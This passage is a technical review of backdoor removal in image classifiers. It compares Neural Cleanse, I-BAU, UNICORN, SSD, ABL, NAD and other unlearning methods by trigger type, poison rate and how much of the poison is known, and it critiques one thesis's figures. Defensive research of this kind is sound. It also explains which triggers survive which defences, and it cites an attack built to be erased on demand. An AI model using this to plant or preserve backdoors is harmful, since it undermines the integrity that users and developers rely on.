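Neural Cleanse and BaEraser finish searching before they start to change the network. Once the weights change, though, a different trigger may become the most harmful one. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, put the search and the repair into one objective:

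$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le C}\;H(\delta,\theta),\qquad H(\delta,\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),y_i)$$

The inner search looks for one perturbation $\delta$, no larger than $C$, that most increases the loss on the correct labels when added to all $n$ clean images. The outer step then applies relabelling to the perturbed images, changing the weights so that the network classifies them correctly. Because the search uses only the correct labels, the defender doesn't need to know the target class or assume that there is only one.

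An obvious way to solve this is to alternate between finding a perturbation and training against it. Zeng and colleagues ran a version of this twenty times, and the ASR fell slowly and erratically, with large differences between runs. They blame this partly on the existing method for finding a shared perturbation, which adds up perturbations made for single images, and these can cancel each other out. They also blame the training step, which treats $\delta$ as fixed. This is justified only if the search has found the worst perturbation.

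I-BAU, their own algorithm, searches for the shared perturbation directly and adds a correction to the training step. The perturbation that the search finds depends on the weights, so the full gradient has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta H+\left(\frac{\partial\delta}{\partial\theta}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_\delta H,\qquad \frac{\partial\delta}{\partial\theta}\approx-\left(\nabla^2_{\delta\delta}H\right)^{-1}\nabla^2_{\delta\theta}H$$

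Ordinary alternation uses only the first part. The second part accounts for how the perturbation would change with the weights, and the sum of the two parts is the implicit hypergradient. It is called "implicit" because the implicit function theorem gives $\partial\delta/\partial\theta$ without differentiating through the steps of the search.

To illustrate the correction, let $\theta$ and $\delta be single numbers and let $H=\theta\delta-\delta^2/2$. The worst perturbation is $\delta=\theta$, so the worst-case loss is $\theta^2/2$, which has a slope of 1 at $\theta=1$. Suppose the search stops early, at $\delta=0.8$. Treating $\delta$ as fixed gives a slope of 0.8. The correction adds the product of $\partial\delta/\partial\theta=1$ and $\nabla_\delta H=\theta-\delta=0.2$, which gives the correct slope of 1. The correction is exact here because $H$ is quadratic, but it is an approximation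 in a neural network.

Zeng and colleagues tested seven triggers on CIFAR-10, each in its own network, with a poison rate of 20% and 5,000 clean images for the defender. I-BAU cut the attack success rate (ASR) from at least 98% to between 3.4% and 18.3%, while clean accuracy fell by 1.3 to 2.5 points. Neural Cleanse beat I-BAU on the white square, reducing the ASR to 8.8% compared with 12.3%. But it left an ASR of 34% for a Hello Kitty picture blended over the whole image and 47% for a smooth whole-image pattern, where I-BAU left 13% and 18%. In an attack that moved every class to the next one along, Neural Cleanse lowered the ASR only from 85.0% to 82.9%, whereas I-BAU lowered it to 10.5% but lost six points of accuracy.

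The CIFAR-10 comparison favours I-BAU a little, because the team reported its results at the point where its accuracy had fallen to roughly that of the best competing method. A defender in practice has no such stopping rule. I-BAU took about 7 seconds on average to bring the ASR below 20%, compared with 385 for Neural Cleanse. With only 100 clean images, it reduced the ASR of a watermark trigger to 4%, though accuracy fell from 84.9% to 76.9%.

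Later results are more mixed. In a comparison in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024), I-BAU cut the ASR of a BadNets backdoor from 95.0% to 1.2%. Against a blended trigger, it reduced the ASR only from 99.9% to 50.5%, and accuracy fell from 93.5% to 87.0%. I-BAU was also unstable in the comparison of nine removal methods in the next section. Neural Cleanse again worked well against BadNets in the 2024 test, with an ASR of 1.3%, but on the blended trigger neither its ASR nor its accuracy changed, most likely because it flagged no class and so never retrained the network.

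### Tiles, lines and colour shifts under a small mask

According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger overwrites a small local area, such as a square or a sticker. The three triggers from the previous section's calculation, on a 32-by-32-pixel image, show what this assumption implies.

A mask with the value 1 on 16 pixels and 0 everywhere else reproduces an opaque four-by-four tile exactly, and the mask's size is only 16. In *UNICORN*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023) trained twenty CIFAR-10 networks with a small yellow patch as the trigger. Neural Cleanse flagged nineteen of them and wrongly flagged one of twenty clean networks.

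None of the three teams tested a line as a trigger, so how well removal would work on one can only be inferred. A line one pixel thick across the image has a mask size of 32. The penalty adds up mask values regardless of their position, so this line gets the same penalty as a block of four by eight pixels. Its mask size is far below the 196 pixels at which the outlier test still worked on traffic signs. A line six pixels thick would have a mask size of 192, close to that limit.

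If the network responds to part of a thin line, the penalty favours the shortest piece that works. The defender then trains against that piece alone, and the rest of the line might still activate the backdoor. The PubFig reconstruction was less than a third of the size of the real square, which suggests that the penalty does trim triggers in this way. Abad, Franch and colleagues later found that relabelling can also fail against alternative triggers that the attacker never used.

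A colour shift breaks the assumption because the mask formula needs a large mask to approximate it and can't reproduce it exactly. Suppose the attacker adds 0.1 to the red channel everywhere. The formula can only blend each pixel towards a fixed colour, so its closest match is to blend the whole image slightly towards full red. Raising red from 0.5 to 0.6 this way takes a mask value of 0.2. Over 1,024 pixels, that adds up to about 205, nearly thirteen times the size of the tile's mask, so the target class may no longer stand out. The same mask value adds 0.2 where the image has no red and nothing where red is already at its maximum, and it pulls green and blue towards fixed values too.

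Detection tests support this. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Color Backdoor*, used a uniform colour shift as the trigger, and the anomaly index stayed below 2. They explain that their trigger is more like a transformation of the image than a fixed patch. When Wang, Mei and colleagues used a photo filter called 1977, Neural Cleanse flagged only two of twenty networks. Its reconstructed triggers for three such filters worked on 64% to 74% of images, compared with 92% for the patch. These results suggest that Neural Cleanse would fail to remove a colour backdoor, but neither team tested this by retraining a network with the faulty reconstructions.

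The search can sometimes find a working pattern even when the trigger covers the whole image. When the trigger was a set of faint stripes across the image, Neural Cleanse found patterns that worked on 90% of images. This doesn't show that the patterns looked like the stripes, or that training against them would have removed the backdoor.

I-BAU has no mask and limits only the Euclidean size of the perturbation, to 10 in Zeng and colleagues' experiments. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the tile (3.5), the thin line (4.9) and the red shift (3.2) all fit within this limit. A single perturbation can represent the red shift exactly, except where a pixel is already near its maximum. A photo filter is harder to represent because it changes each pixel by an amount that depends on the pixel's original colour. Zeng and colleagues tested neither a colour shift nor a filter. In their single-target tests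 on CIFAR-10, the smooth and blended whole-image patterns had the highest ASRs after I-BAU.

UNICORN, proposed by Wang, Mei and colleagues, keeps a small mask but applies it to a different representation of the image. Two networks learn to convert the image into that representation and back, and the search changes only a small part of the representation. If the representation stored the average red level as one number, for instance, the red shift would change that number instead of 1,024 pixels. UNICORN flagged all twenty networks with the 1977 filter, and its reconstructed triggers for the three filters worked on 95% to 98% of images. It took 2.7 times as long as Neural Cleanse. The team tested detection and reconstruction, but not whether training against these better reconstructions removes a filter backdoor.

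## Four triggers and nine removal methods compared on one network

No published experiment appears to have applied the same unlearning procedure to a line, a tile and a colour shift on otherwise identical networks. Song's Aalborg University master's thesis, *Data Poisoning in Machine Learning*, evaluates fine-tuning against a white square and a faint noise pattern. Aramandla's Cambridge master's thesis, *Evaluating Backdoor Unlearning* (2024), comes closer, testing nine removal methods against four triggers on one network design. One trigger is a tile and another acts mainly on colour, but none is a line.

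### The triggers and the forget sets

Every network was a ResNet-18 trained for 200 passes through CIFAR-10, with airplane as the target class. The tile was a solid 8×8-pixel patch that Aramandla blended into the image at 20% opacity. Two other triggers, a noise pattern and a checkerboard, covered the whole image at the same opacity.

The last was a frequency trigger. Aramandla converted each image from red, green and blue into one brightness channel and two colour channels, then applied a discrete cosine transform, which expresses an image as a sum of waves ranging from broad gradients to fine ripples. Adding 32 to the strength of certain waves, mainly in the colour channels, and converting back leaves a ripple of colour that people don't notice. This is the closest of the four to a colour trigger, although it doesn't shift every pixel in the same direction as a green cast would.

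Using each trigger at poison rates of 1% and 10% produced eight poisoned networks, all with an ASR above 95% before removal. Aramandla left airplanes out of the triggered test images, so a network with no backdoor and 90% clean accuracy should have an ASR of about 1%.

Aramandla built forget sets of known purity, in which 100%, 80%, 50% or 20% of the images were poisoned, rather than trying to detect the poisoned images. Each forget set was as large as the full set of poisoned images. At a poison rate of 10%, for instance, there were 5,000 poisoned images, so a forget set at 50% purity held 2,500 of them and 2,500 clean images. The other 2,500 poisoned images stayed in the data that the defender believed to be clean. A result at 50% purity therefore reflects two errors, forgetting clean images and keeping poisoned ones.

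### How four methods use the poisoned images

The simplest method is retraining without the forget set, either from scratch or from a saved earlier version of the network.

PSS alternates between gradient ascent and relearning. (The letters stand for "poisoned sample sensitivity", after a way of detecting poison that Aramandla did not need.) With learning rate $\eta$, each round raises the loss on the forget set and then lowers it on the retain set:

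$$\theta'=\theta+\eta\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}[\ell(f_\theta(x^t),y^*)],\qquad \theta''=\theta'-\eta\,\nabla_{\theta'}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_r}[\ell(f_{\theta'}(x),y)]$$

The relearning step repairs ordinary accuracy, but any missed poison in the retain set can restore the backdoor.

ABL, or anti-backdoor learning, is the method that Li, Koren and colleagues proposed in 2021. Their version first finds the poison by exploiting how quickly a network learns it. Training uses the loss

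$$\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{sign}(\ell(f_\theta(x),y)-\gamma)\cdot\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big]$$

which pushes an image's loss back up whenever it falls below a set value $\gamma$. Most clean images hover around $\gamma$, while the poisoned ones drop below it anyway. The method sets aside the 1% of images with the lowest loss and later applies gradient ascent to them. Aramandla skipped the search, since the forget sets were ready-made, and followed the published code in fine-tuning the network on supposedly clean data before the ascent began. ABL and PSS thus use the same two ingredients in a different order. In PSS, relearning follows every round of ascent, whereas in Aramandla's ABL nothing comes after the ascent to bring the backdoor back or to repair the damage.

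Selective synaptic dampening (SSD) involves no further training. Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, designed it for deleting data in general, and Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024) later turned to defenders who have found only part of the poison. SSD scores the importance of each weight $\theta_i$ to a set of images by how strongly the weight affects the probability of their labels:

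$$I_i(D)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \ln p_\theta(y\mid x)}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^{2}\right]$$

It selects a weight if the weight matters much more to the forget set than to the whole training set $D$, and then shrinks it in proportion:

$$\text{if } I_i(D_f)>s\,I_i(D),\qquad \theta_i\leftarrow\min\left(\frac{d\,I_i(D)}{I_i(D_f)},\,1\right)\theta_i$$

The defender chooses the selection weight $s$ and the dampening constant $d$. With $s=10$ and $d=1$, a weight with an importance of 50 to the forget set and 2 to the training set has a ratio of 25, so SSD cuts it to 4% of its value. A weight with importances of 8 and 2 has a ratio of 4, so SSD leaves it unchanged. Raising $s$ selects fewer weights, so Aramandla's description of a higher value as "potentially leading to more aggressive forgetting" is backwards under this formula.

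The right value of $s$ depends on the poison rate. Importance is an average over images, so if a share $r$ of the training set and a share $q$ of the forget set are poisoned, and a weight has importance $P$ to poisoned images and $C$ to clean ones, its ratio is

$$\frac{qP+(1-q)C}{rP+(1-r)C}$$

For $q$ above $r$, this cannot exceed $q/r$, even for a weight that affects only the backdoor. With a half-pure forget set, the limit is 50 at a poison rate of 1% and 5 at a rate of 10%. A selection weight of 10 could find the backdoor's weights in the first case, but would select nothing in the second and leave the network unchanged. A defender who doesn't know the poison rate has no obvious way to choose the selection weight.

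### What remained of each backdoor

Most of the backdoors nearly disappeared when the forget set contained only poisoned images. Each cell below gives the ASR and, in brackets, the clean accuracy, both in per cent.

| Poison rate | Method | Blended noise | Checkerboard | Patch | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 99.51 (91.6) | 99.95 (91.1) | 99.50 (88.7) | 95.52 (89.1) |
| 1% | Retraining | 11.95 (82.9) | 11.30 (82.7) | 8.40 (82.9) | 15.13 (82.7) |
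| 1% | PSS | 1.80 (91.8) | 10.61 (90.5) | 7.10 (88.9) | 64.45 (89.0) |
| 1% | ABL | 0.80 (90.0) | 4.90 (91.9) | 2.90 (90.9) | 12.90 (91.5) |
| 1% | SSD | 0.64 (88.5) | 1.55 (88.2) | 25.92 (86.7) | 12.22 (78.2) |
| 10% | None | 99.96 (91.5) | 100.00 (90.1) | 96.38 (86.7) | 99.95 (89.3) |
| 10% | Retraining | 1.24 (83.0) | 6.98 (84.4) | 2.12 (83.0) | 16.89 (85.3) |
| 10% | PSS | 0.23 (91.4) | 9.53 (90.2) | 1.00 (84.2) | 0.60 (89.2) |
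| 10% | ABL | 0.70 (90.7) | 6.10 (90.8) | 1.00 (91.0) | 1.30 (90.2) |
| 10% | SSD | 0.43 (90.9) | 17.75 (90.2) | 7.45 (85.0) | 9.80 (81.7) |

The frequency trigger's ASR after retraining was oddly high, at 15% and 17%. No poison was left in the data, and a network with 83% accuracy and no backdoor should have an ASR of about 2%. Perhaps Aramandla restarted from a checkpoint that had already learned part of the backdoor. Or the colour ripple may make even a clean network mistake some pictures for airplanes, in which case an ASR of about 10% after the other methods is not necessarily a remnant of the backdoor. Testing the trigger on an unpoisoned network would show whether it does, but Aramandla reports no such test.

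SSD lost more accuracy on the frequency trigger than on any other, about 11 points at a poison rate of 1% and 8 points at 10%. It lost 2 points on the patch trigger at both rates. The larger loss would be expected if the network detects a colour ripple with weights that it also uses for ordinary pictures, since SSD shrinks those weights and does no training to repair them. PSS and ABL, which train on supposedly clean data, removed the frequency trigger at 10% poison with no loss of accuracy, so SSD's loss may depend on both the shared weights and the lack of further training.

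The results with a half-pure forget set are much worse.

| Poison rate | Method | Blended noise | Checkerboard | Patch | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Retraining | 73.55 (84.4) | 99.31 (84.3) | 95.40 (84.6) | 61.71 (81.4) |
| 1% | PSS | 85.60 (91.3) | 100.00 (90.6) | 98.56 (88.6) | 87.45 (88.8) |
| 1% | ABL | 59.67 (91.2) | 95.20 (90.8) | 89.30 (91.0) | 85.40 (91.4) |
| 1% | SSD | 4.42 (91.5) | 4.36 (90.9) | 99.90 (88.4) | 77.40 (88.5) |
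| 10% | Retraining | 97.76 (84.5) | 99.95 (82.7) | 78.12 (81.3) | 99.03 (82.7) |
| 10% | PSS | 99.84 (89.9) | 100.00 (90.2) | 93.84 (85.0) | 99.96 (87.5) |
| 10% | ABL | 0.20 (76.0) | 0.01 (59.2) | 2.00 (90.0) | 6.20 (91.0) |
| 10% | SSD | 12.35 (91.5) | 100.00 (90.8) | 4.11 (86.7) | 99.97 (89.0) |

SSD removed a different trigger at each poison rate. At 1%, it left an ASR of 4.36% for the checkerboard, which covers the whole image, and 99.90% for the patch, which is a tile. At 10%, the checkerboard stayed at 100% and the patch fell to 4.11%. Testing only one of these rates would have suggested a conclusion about tiles and whole-image patterns that the other rate contradicts.

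With retraining, the easiest trigger to remove also depended on the rate. It was the frequency trigger at 1% and the patch at 10%, but these still had ASRs of 62% and 78%. PSS left an ASR of at least 70% on all eight networks even at 80% purity, so its ranking of the triggers means little. The relearning step probably taught the networks the missed poison again.

ABL's result for the checkerboard at 10% has the lowest ASR in either table, 0.01%, but it is one of the worst outcomes because clean accuracy fell from 90.1% to 59.2%. If a network with that accuracy spread its errors evenly, it would label about 4.5% of the triggered images as airplanes. This one did so for roughly one image in 10,000, because gradient ascent had driven it away from the airplane label altogether. Airplanes are a tenth of the test images, so misclassifying all of them would lower accuracy by about 10 points. The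 network lost 31, so it also got worse at recognizing other classes.

Aramandla concludes that ABL copes well with small and inaccurate forget sets, and describes it as efficient at a poison rate of 10% even when only 20% of the forget set is poisoned. The thesis's figures support this for two of the four triggers. At 20% purity, ABL left an ASR of 2.2% for the noise trigger and 7.3% for the checkerboard, but 98.0% for the patch and 96.4% for the frequency trigger, so the average of about 51% is not close to the result for any of them.

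### Repairs that use only clean images

The other five methods use only clean images, and Aramandla gave them between 100 and 3,000. Two fine-tune the network, one adjusting all of it and the other only its last few layers. Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) disturbs the network's units one at a time to find those that most readily push the output towards the backdoor, then sets their weights to zero. I-BAU searches for a harmful perturbation and trains the network against it.

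Neural attention distillation (NAD) uses two copies of the poisoned network. The defender fine-tunes one copy on the clean images and calls it the teacher. The other copy, the student, then learns to respond to the same parts of each picture as the teacher does. For a layer $l$ whose channels produce the outputs $F^l_c$, the attention map adds up the size of the response at each position:

$$A^l=\sum_c |F^l_c|^p$$

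The student, marked $S$, minimises its ordinary loss plus the distance between its maps and the teacher's, marked $T$:

$$\ell(f_S(x),y)+\sum_l\beta_l\left\lVert\frac{A^l_S}{\lVert A^l_S\rVert_2}-\frac{A^l_T}{\lVert A^l_T\rVert_2}\right\rVert_2$$

The power $p$ determines how much the strongest responses dominate the map, and $\beta_l$ sets the weight of layer $l$. The method is meant to make the student stop using internal responses that helped the trigger work, even though none of the images used for removal contain the trigger.

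With 500 clean images, NAD brought the ASR below 4% for the noise and below 8% for the patch at both poison rates. The frequency trigger's ASR was still 29% and 35%. The checkerboard's was 7% with 1% poison and 52% with 10%. With only 100 clean images, one checkerboard network's accuracy dropped to 50%. Aramandla observes that more clean images improved NAD's accuracy, but on the patch network with 1% poison, accuracy fell from 81% with 100 images to 62% with 3,000.

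ANP with 3,000 images left less than 1% of the noise backdoor and about 15% of the checkerboard backdoor at both poison rates, 1% and 10%. The patch and frequency backdoors were harder to remove at the lower rate. ANP left 34% of the patch backdoor at 1% poison and 4% at 10%, and 60% and 8% of the frequency backdoor at the same rates. Plain fine-tuning with 500 images removed less of the noise backdoor at the higher rate, leaving an ASR of 6% at 1% poison and 96% at 10%.

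*LoRA as Oracle* (2026) proposes choosing the repair according to the trigger. If a search recovers a compact trigger, the defender stamps it on clean images and trains the network on them with their true labels. If the search finds a diffuse pattern, the defender fine-tunes on clean images alone, on the reasoning that a whole-image trigger overlaps with features already used for clean images. Aramandla's fine-tuning runs offer mixed support for this. With 3,000 clean images and a poison rate of 1%, the patch kept the highest ASR after fine-tuning, at 66%, which fits the proposal. Among the whole-image triggers, however, fine-tuning cut the ASR of the blended noise to 1.0% but left the checkerboard at 43% and the frequency trigger at 47%.

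I-BAU worked well on the patch, sometimes with 100 clean images, but collapsed on other triggers. Aramandla recorded a clean accuracy of zero and an ASR of 100% in 12 of the 40 I-BAU runs, and attributes this to exploding gradients, meaning updates so large that they wreck the weights.

Aramandla's thesis describes a clean test set of all 10,000 images, but the I-BAU accuracy figures, at least, look as though they exclude the target class, airplanes. A ruined network that labels everything "airplane" should still get 10% on the full CIFAR-10 test set, because a tenth of the pictures are airplanes. It gets zero only if the test leaves them out. Another I-BAU run has an accuracy of 11.11% and an ASR of zero, which is what a network would score by giving every picture in the other nine classes the same non-airplane label. Accuracy measured without airplanes can't show damage to the network's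 recognition of them, and airplanes are the class unlearning is most likely to damage.

### Chance, tuning and trigger strength

Aramandla reports a single value for each setting, with no repeated runs or measure of spread. The tables cover many methods and purities, but only one poisoned network for each trigger at each poison rate. If one of these networks happened to learn its trigger unusually strongly, that would affect the results of every method applied to it.

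*SoK*, a review of backdoor defences that also includes more than 3,000 new experiments, gives some idea of how large such accidents are. In it, Abad and colleagues repeated one setting ten times for each of a range of defences, using a ResNet-18, CIFAR-100, the BadNets attack and a poison rate of 0.5%. Clean accuracy hardly changed for most defences, but the ASR fluctuated strongly for more than half of them. The dataset and most of the defences differ from Aramandla's, so the size of the swings doesn't carry over directly, but they are still reason enough not to base a theory on one cell of a table. The thesis may also contain plain errors. For retraining on the noise trigger at 10% poison and 80% purity, it lists an accuracy of 90.44% and an ASR of 83.02%. Every other accuracy for retraining lies between 78% and 86%, so someone probably swapped the two numbers.

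A second problem is that Aramandla adjusted the methods' settings to suit the attack, the poison rate and the forget set. SSD in particular had no selection weight that worked throughout, which the bound of $q/r$ helps to explain. SSD's 4.36% and 99.90% may therefore come from different settings, one well tuned and the other not. On the patch network with 10% poison, the ASR after SSD was 7.45% with a pure forget set and 4.11% with a half-pure one. Replacing poisoned images with clean ones shouldn't improve the removal, so a difference in settings is the more likely cause.

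Several methods also ran until the ASR was low enough or they had made a fixed number of passes. The stopping point can matter as much as the trigger. For the noise trigger at 1% poison, Aramandla found that ABL reached much the same ASR with a less pure forget set as with a purer one, but needed more passes. On the checkerboard, extra passes lowered clean accuracy. A defender without trusted triggered images can't use the ASR to decide when to stop.

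The triggers differ in area and strength as well as shape. On a mid-grey image, blending in black or white at 20% opacity changes each pixel value by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Over the 64 pixels of the patch, that gives a Euclidean size of about 1.4. A black-and-white checkerboard over all 1,024 pixels has a size of about 5.5, four times as large, and covers 16 times the area. The frequency trigger is probably the faintest. With the usual scaling of the cosine transform, adding 32 to one wave has a Euclidean size of about 0.13 in that colour channel. Aramandla would have had to change dozens of waves to match the patch, but the thesis doesn't say how many were changed. A difference in results between the patch and the checkerboard could therefore come from shape, area or strength, and the frequency trigger differs from both in all three.

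The noise and checkerboard triggers are a better pair to compare, because both cover the whole image at the same opacity. Four methods use poisoned images, and testing each at two poison rates and four purities gives 32 comparisons. The noise trigger ended with the lower ASR in 27 of them, and three of the five exceptions were SSD at a poison rate of 1%. With 3,000 clean images, NAD, ANP and fine-tuning the whole network also left less of the noise backdoor than of the checkerboard backdoor at both poison rates, although fine-tuning the last layers left more.

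This is the best evidence in the thesis that a trigger's appearance affects removal, but it comes from only four poisoned networks. The 32 comparisons reuse those networks, so they are much weaker evidence than 32 independent tests. The checkerboard and noise patterns also aren't exactly matched. Black and white squares change pixels more than noise with many mid-greys does, so the checkerboard may simply be the stronger trigger. Part of the gap might also be unrelated to the backdoor, if a regular grid over a picture makes any network somewhat more likely to classify it as "airplane". Training several networks on each pattern, with equal contrast and an unpoisoned network for comparison, would test these explanations with little compute.

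An attacker can also deliberately make a trigger easy to unlearn. In *Injection, Attack and Erasure*, Song, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a trigger generator against a simulated unlearning step so that the attacker could later have the evidence erased.

### Larger comparisons

Studies with many more runs also find that the attack makes a large difference, but they don't produce a simple ranking of triggers. In *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024) tested sixteen repairs that use only clean images against eight attacks. They used three datasets, four network designs and poison rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, and repeated each repair ten times with different random samples of clean images, for a total of 122,236 experiments. They kept each method's default or published settings instead of tuning them to the attack, so one of the main doubts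 about Aramandla's results doesn't apply to theirs.

The two attacks that were hardest to remove across most of the repairs were Blended, which lays a faint picture such as Hello Kitty over the whole image, and SSBA, which adds a barely visible pattern that differs from image to image. Both triggers cover the whole picture, but so do the triggers of four of the other six attacks, which did not stand out in the same way. One of those four, BPP, was among the attacks that a pruning method removed well, but the same method did worse on Blended than any other repair in the group that Dunnett and colleagues examined closely.

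BadNets, which uses a small square in a fixed place, was not reliably easy to remove. Its ASR after repair varied widely for all but two of the methods in that group. Dunnett and colleagues call this surprising, since nearly every defence in the field starts from BadNets. Aramandla's results for a patch trigger varied in a similar way, from almost no removal to almost complete removal.

The methods in the previous section were based on the idea that the search for a trigger should suit its form, with a penalty on mask size for small triggers and a limit on Euclidean size for spread-out ones. Dunnett and colleagues found that this matching helped little. Methods with a size penalty were not noticeably better against sparse triggers, and a Euclidean limit did not ensure success against Blended or SSBA.

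They found that the poison rate made little difference to most repairs, with the clear exception of FT-SAM, a variant of fine-tuning. This appears to contradict Aramandla, but none of their sixteen methods uses poisoned images, so they did not test retraining, PSS, ABL or SSD, the methods for which Aramandla's reversals are largest. They also summarise thousands of runs by their medians and spread, and opposite reversals in individual networks could cancel out in a median. Both studies tested NAD and ANP, and for these their larger study is the better guide. The contrast between Aramandla's 34% and 4% for ANP on the patch may be due more to the two particular networks than to the poison rate.

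In their larger study, Dunnett and colleagues found NAD about as good as plain fine-tuning overall, with more variable accuracy. Aramandla recommends NAD when clean data are scarce, but its accuracy fell markedly when Dunnett and colleagues reduced the clean data to ten or two images per class. Most of the newer methods did not improve much on fine-tuning and a simple pruning method, both from 2018. Even the two that lowered the ASR most consistently, FT-SAM and SAU, another fine-tuning method, often failed to restore the correct label to triggered images.

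The experiments in *SoK* use three other datasets and include some methods that work on poisoned data, such as ABL. Abad and colleagues also used default settings. The choice among BadNets, Blended and an image-warping trigger had little effect on the outcome on the handwritten digits of MNIST, but a large effect on CIFAR-100. NAD cut the ASR to 1% or less for local and additive triggers while keeping accuracy at 60% to 70%. The Narcissus attack resisted most defences, and the ones that suppressed it best did so by reducing clean accuracy to below 10%.

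However, Narcissus also differs from BadNets in being a clean-label attack, so a defence that relies on false labels would struggle with it whatever its trigger looked like. The result shows that the type of attack matters on CIFAR-100, but does not specifically show that the trigger's shape or colour does. Simple triggers were not always easy to defend against either. A defence that groups training images by how well they help to predict one another left BadNets with an ASR of 93.8%.

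ABL also damaged the network in these experiments. Averaged over attacks and network designs on CIFAR-100, clean accuracy after ABL fell from 70% at a poison rate of 0.5% to 18% at 20%. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* reports that several methods designed for deleting data failed to remove the effects of three kinds of poisoning from image classifiers and language models, even with a generous computing budget, though those experiments went beyond backdoors with a visible trigger.

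On ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, differences between triggers hardly mattered because most of the defences failed. ABL, NAD and I-BAU destroyed the network's clean accuracy. Only Metasift kept accuracy high, at about 71%, and ASR below 1% for BadNets, Blended and the warping trigger. It sorts clean images from poisoned ones before training begins, so it doesn't have to make a network unlearn anything.

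## Removal when only some of the poisoned images are known

Sorting the data before training helps only developers who already suspect poisoning. Others learn of it later, from a tip-off or a routine check, and then find only some of the poisoned images. Aramandla's half-pure forget sets also left out some poisoned images, but half of the images in them were clean, which added a second problem. Goel and colleagues studied missed poison on its own, using forget sets that contain only poisoned images but may include as few as a tenth of those in the training data.

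In corrective unlearning as Goel and colleagues define it, the developer doesn't know what kind of manipulation was applied to the images found. A method should raise accuracy on unseen images that the manipulation affects and preserve accuracy on all others. They propose comparing methods by the discovery rate each needs to reach a set accuracy on affected images, say 90% of what retraining achieves when the developer has found all the poison.

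### Why retraining plants the backdoor again

Suppose an attacker has poisoned 500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and the developer finds 100 of them, a discovery rate of 20%. Deleting those leaves 400 poisoned images among 49,900, a poison rate of 0.8%, which is still above the 0.5% at which most of the attacks in Li and colleagues' test worked almost every time. The 400 images all show the same trigger with the same label, so a network retrained from scratch learns the backdoor from them much as the old one did from 500.

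A developer who inspects a random sample of the data will find roughly the same share of the poisoned images. Finding 100 of the 500 takes about 10,000 images, and finding 400 takes about 40,000. The developer who checks 10,000 also learns that 9,900 of them are clean, which is more than three times as many as Aramandla gave any of the repairs that use only clean data. No method in Goel and colleagues' comparison uses these known clean images, so the problem may be easier for a developer who checks at random than their results suggest. A developer who learns of 100 poisoned images from a tip-off has no such checked set, and those 100 may not be representative.

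The developer could also use the poisoned images already found to search for the rest. This might be simple when the trigger is a visible mark in a fixed place, such as white pixels in a corner. Goel and colleagues argue that it may be impossible when the manipulation is hard to detect, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers and the developer may have only a few hundred examples. *Delta-Influence* (2024) uses influence functions, which estimate how much each training image affected a given prediction, to remove poison.

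### Results by discovery rate

The trigger in these experiments turned 0.3% of the pixels white in the bottom right corner, about three pixels of a CIFAR-10 image. Goel and colleagues poisoned 100, 500 or 1,000 images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, varied the share of poisoned images that were known from 10% to 100% in steps of ten points, and repeated each setting three times. They measured accuracy on triggered test images against the true labels, so moving an image from the target class to another wrong class did not count as a success.

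With 500 poisoned images, retraining brought no improvement when fewer than 80% of them had been found, and even finding 80% was not enough. At 80%, only 100 poisoned images remain, or 0.2% of the data.

Two of the other methods, SCRUB and Bad Teacher, start from the poisoned network and use the outputs of a fixed network as a guide. Write $p_\theta(x)$ for the class probabilities that a network with weights $\theta$ gives to image $x$, $\theta_0$ for the poisoned weights, and $d$ for a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. SCRUB alternates between a forgetting step and a preserving step:

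$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[d(p_{\theta_0}(x),p_\theta(x))\big],\qquad \min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{D_r}\big[d(p_{\theta_0}(x),p_\theta(x))+\gamma\,\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big]$$

The forgetting step moves the network away from its old answers on the found images. The preserving step holds it to its old answers, and to the recorded labels, on everything else. Bad Teacher has a similar preserving part, but on the found images it makes the network imitate one with random weights:

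$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[d(p_{\text{rand}}(x),p_\theta(x))\big]+\mathbb{E}_{D_r}\big[d(p_{\theta_0}(x),p_\theta(x))\big]$$

In the example, the 400 missed images are in $D_r$. The poisoned network assigns them to the target class, so both methods train the new network to do the same. Goel and colleagues used SCRUB's forgetting step only in the first 200 of 1,000 updates, as its designers recommend, so the network could relearn the backdoor in the remaining 800. Bad Teacher would have trouble even if all the poisoned images were known, because its randomly initialised teacher gives outputs unrelated to the image.

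| Method | Removal of the backdoor | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | None | 90.52% | 73.79% |
| Retraining | Poor unless nearly all the poison is known | +0.75 points | +0.23 |
| Fine-tuning on leftover data | Poor, worse than SCRUB | +0.97 | +0.40 |
| SCRUB | Poor unless most of the poison is known | +0.69 | +0.09 |
| Bad Teacher | Poor | +0.29 | +0.02 |
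| SSD | Good from a discovery rate of 10% | −8.94 | −3.25 |

The accuracy changes are averages over all discovery rates. SSD was the only method that worked when 50 of the 500 poisoned images were known. It shrinks weights that matter much more to the forget set than to the full training data.

The formula for SSD's importance ratio in the previous section helps to explain this. SSD uses the forget set only to estimate an average, and 50 representative images have the same expected average as 500, with more noise. The missed poison affects only the comparison with the whole training set, where clean images outnumber it. If a weight has an importance of 100 to poisoned images and 1 to clean ones, then at a poison rate of 1% its importance to the whole training set is $0.01\times100+0.99\times1=1.99$, which gives a ratio of about 50. Without any poison in the training set the ratio would be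 100, but 50 is still high enough to stand out. SSD also does no training afterwards, so the network cannot relearn the trigger.

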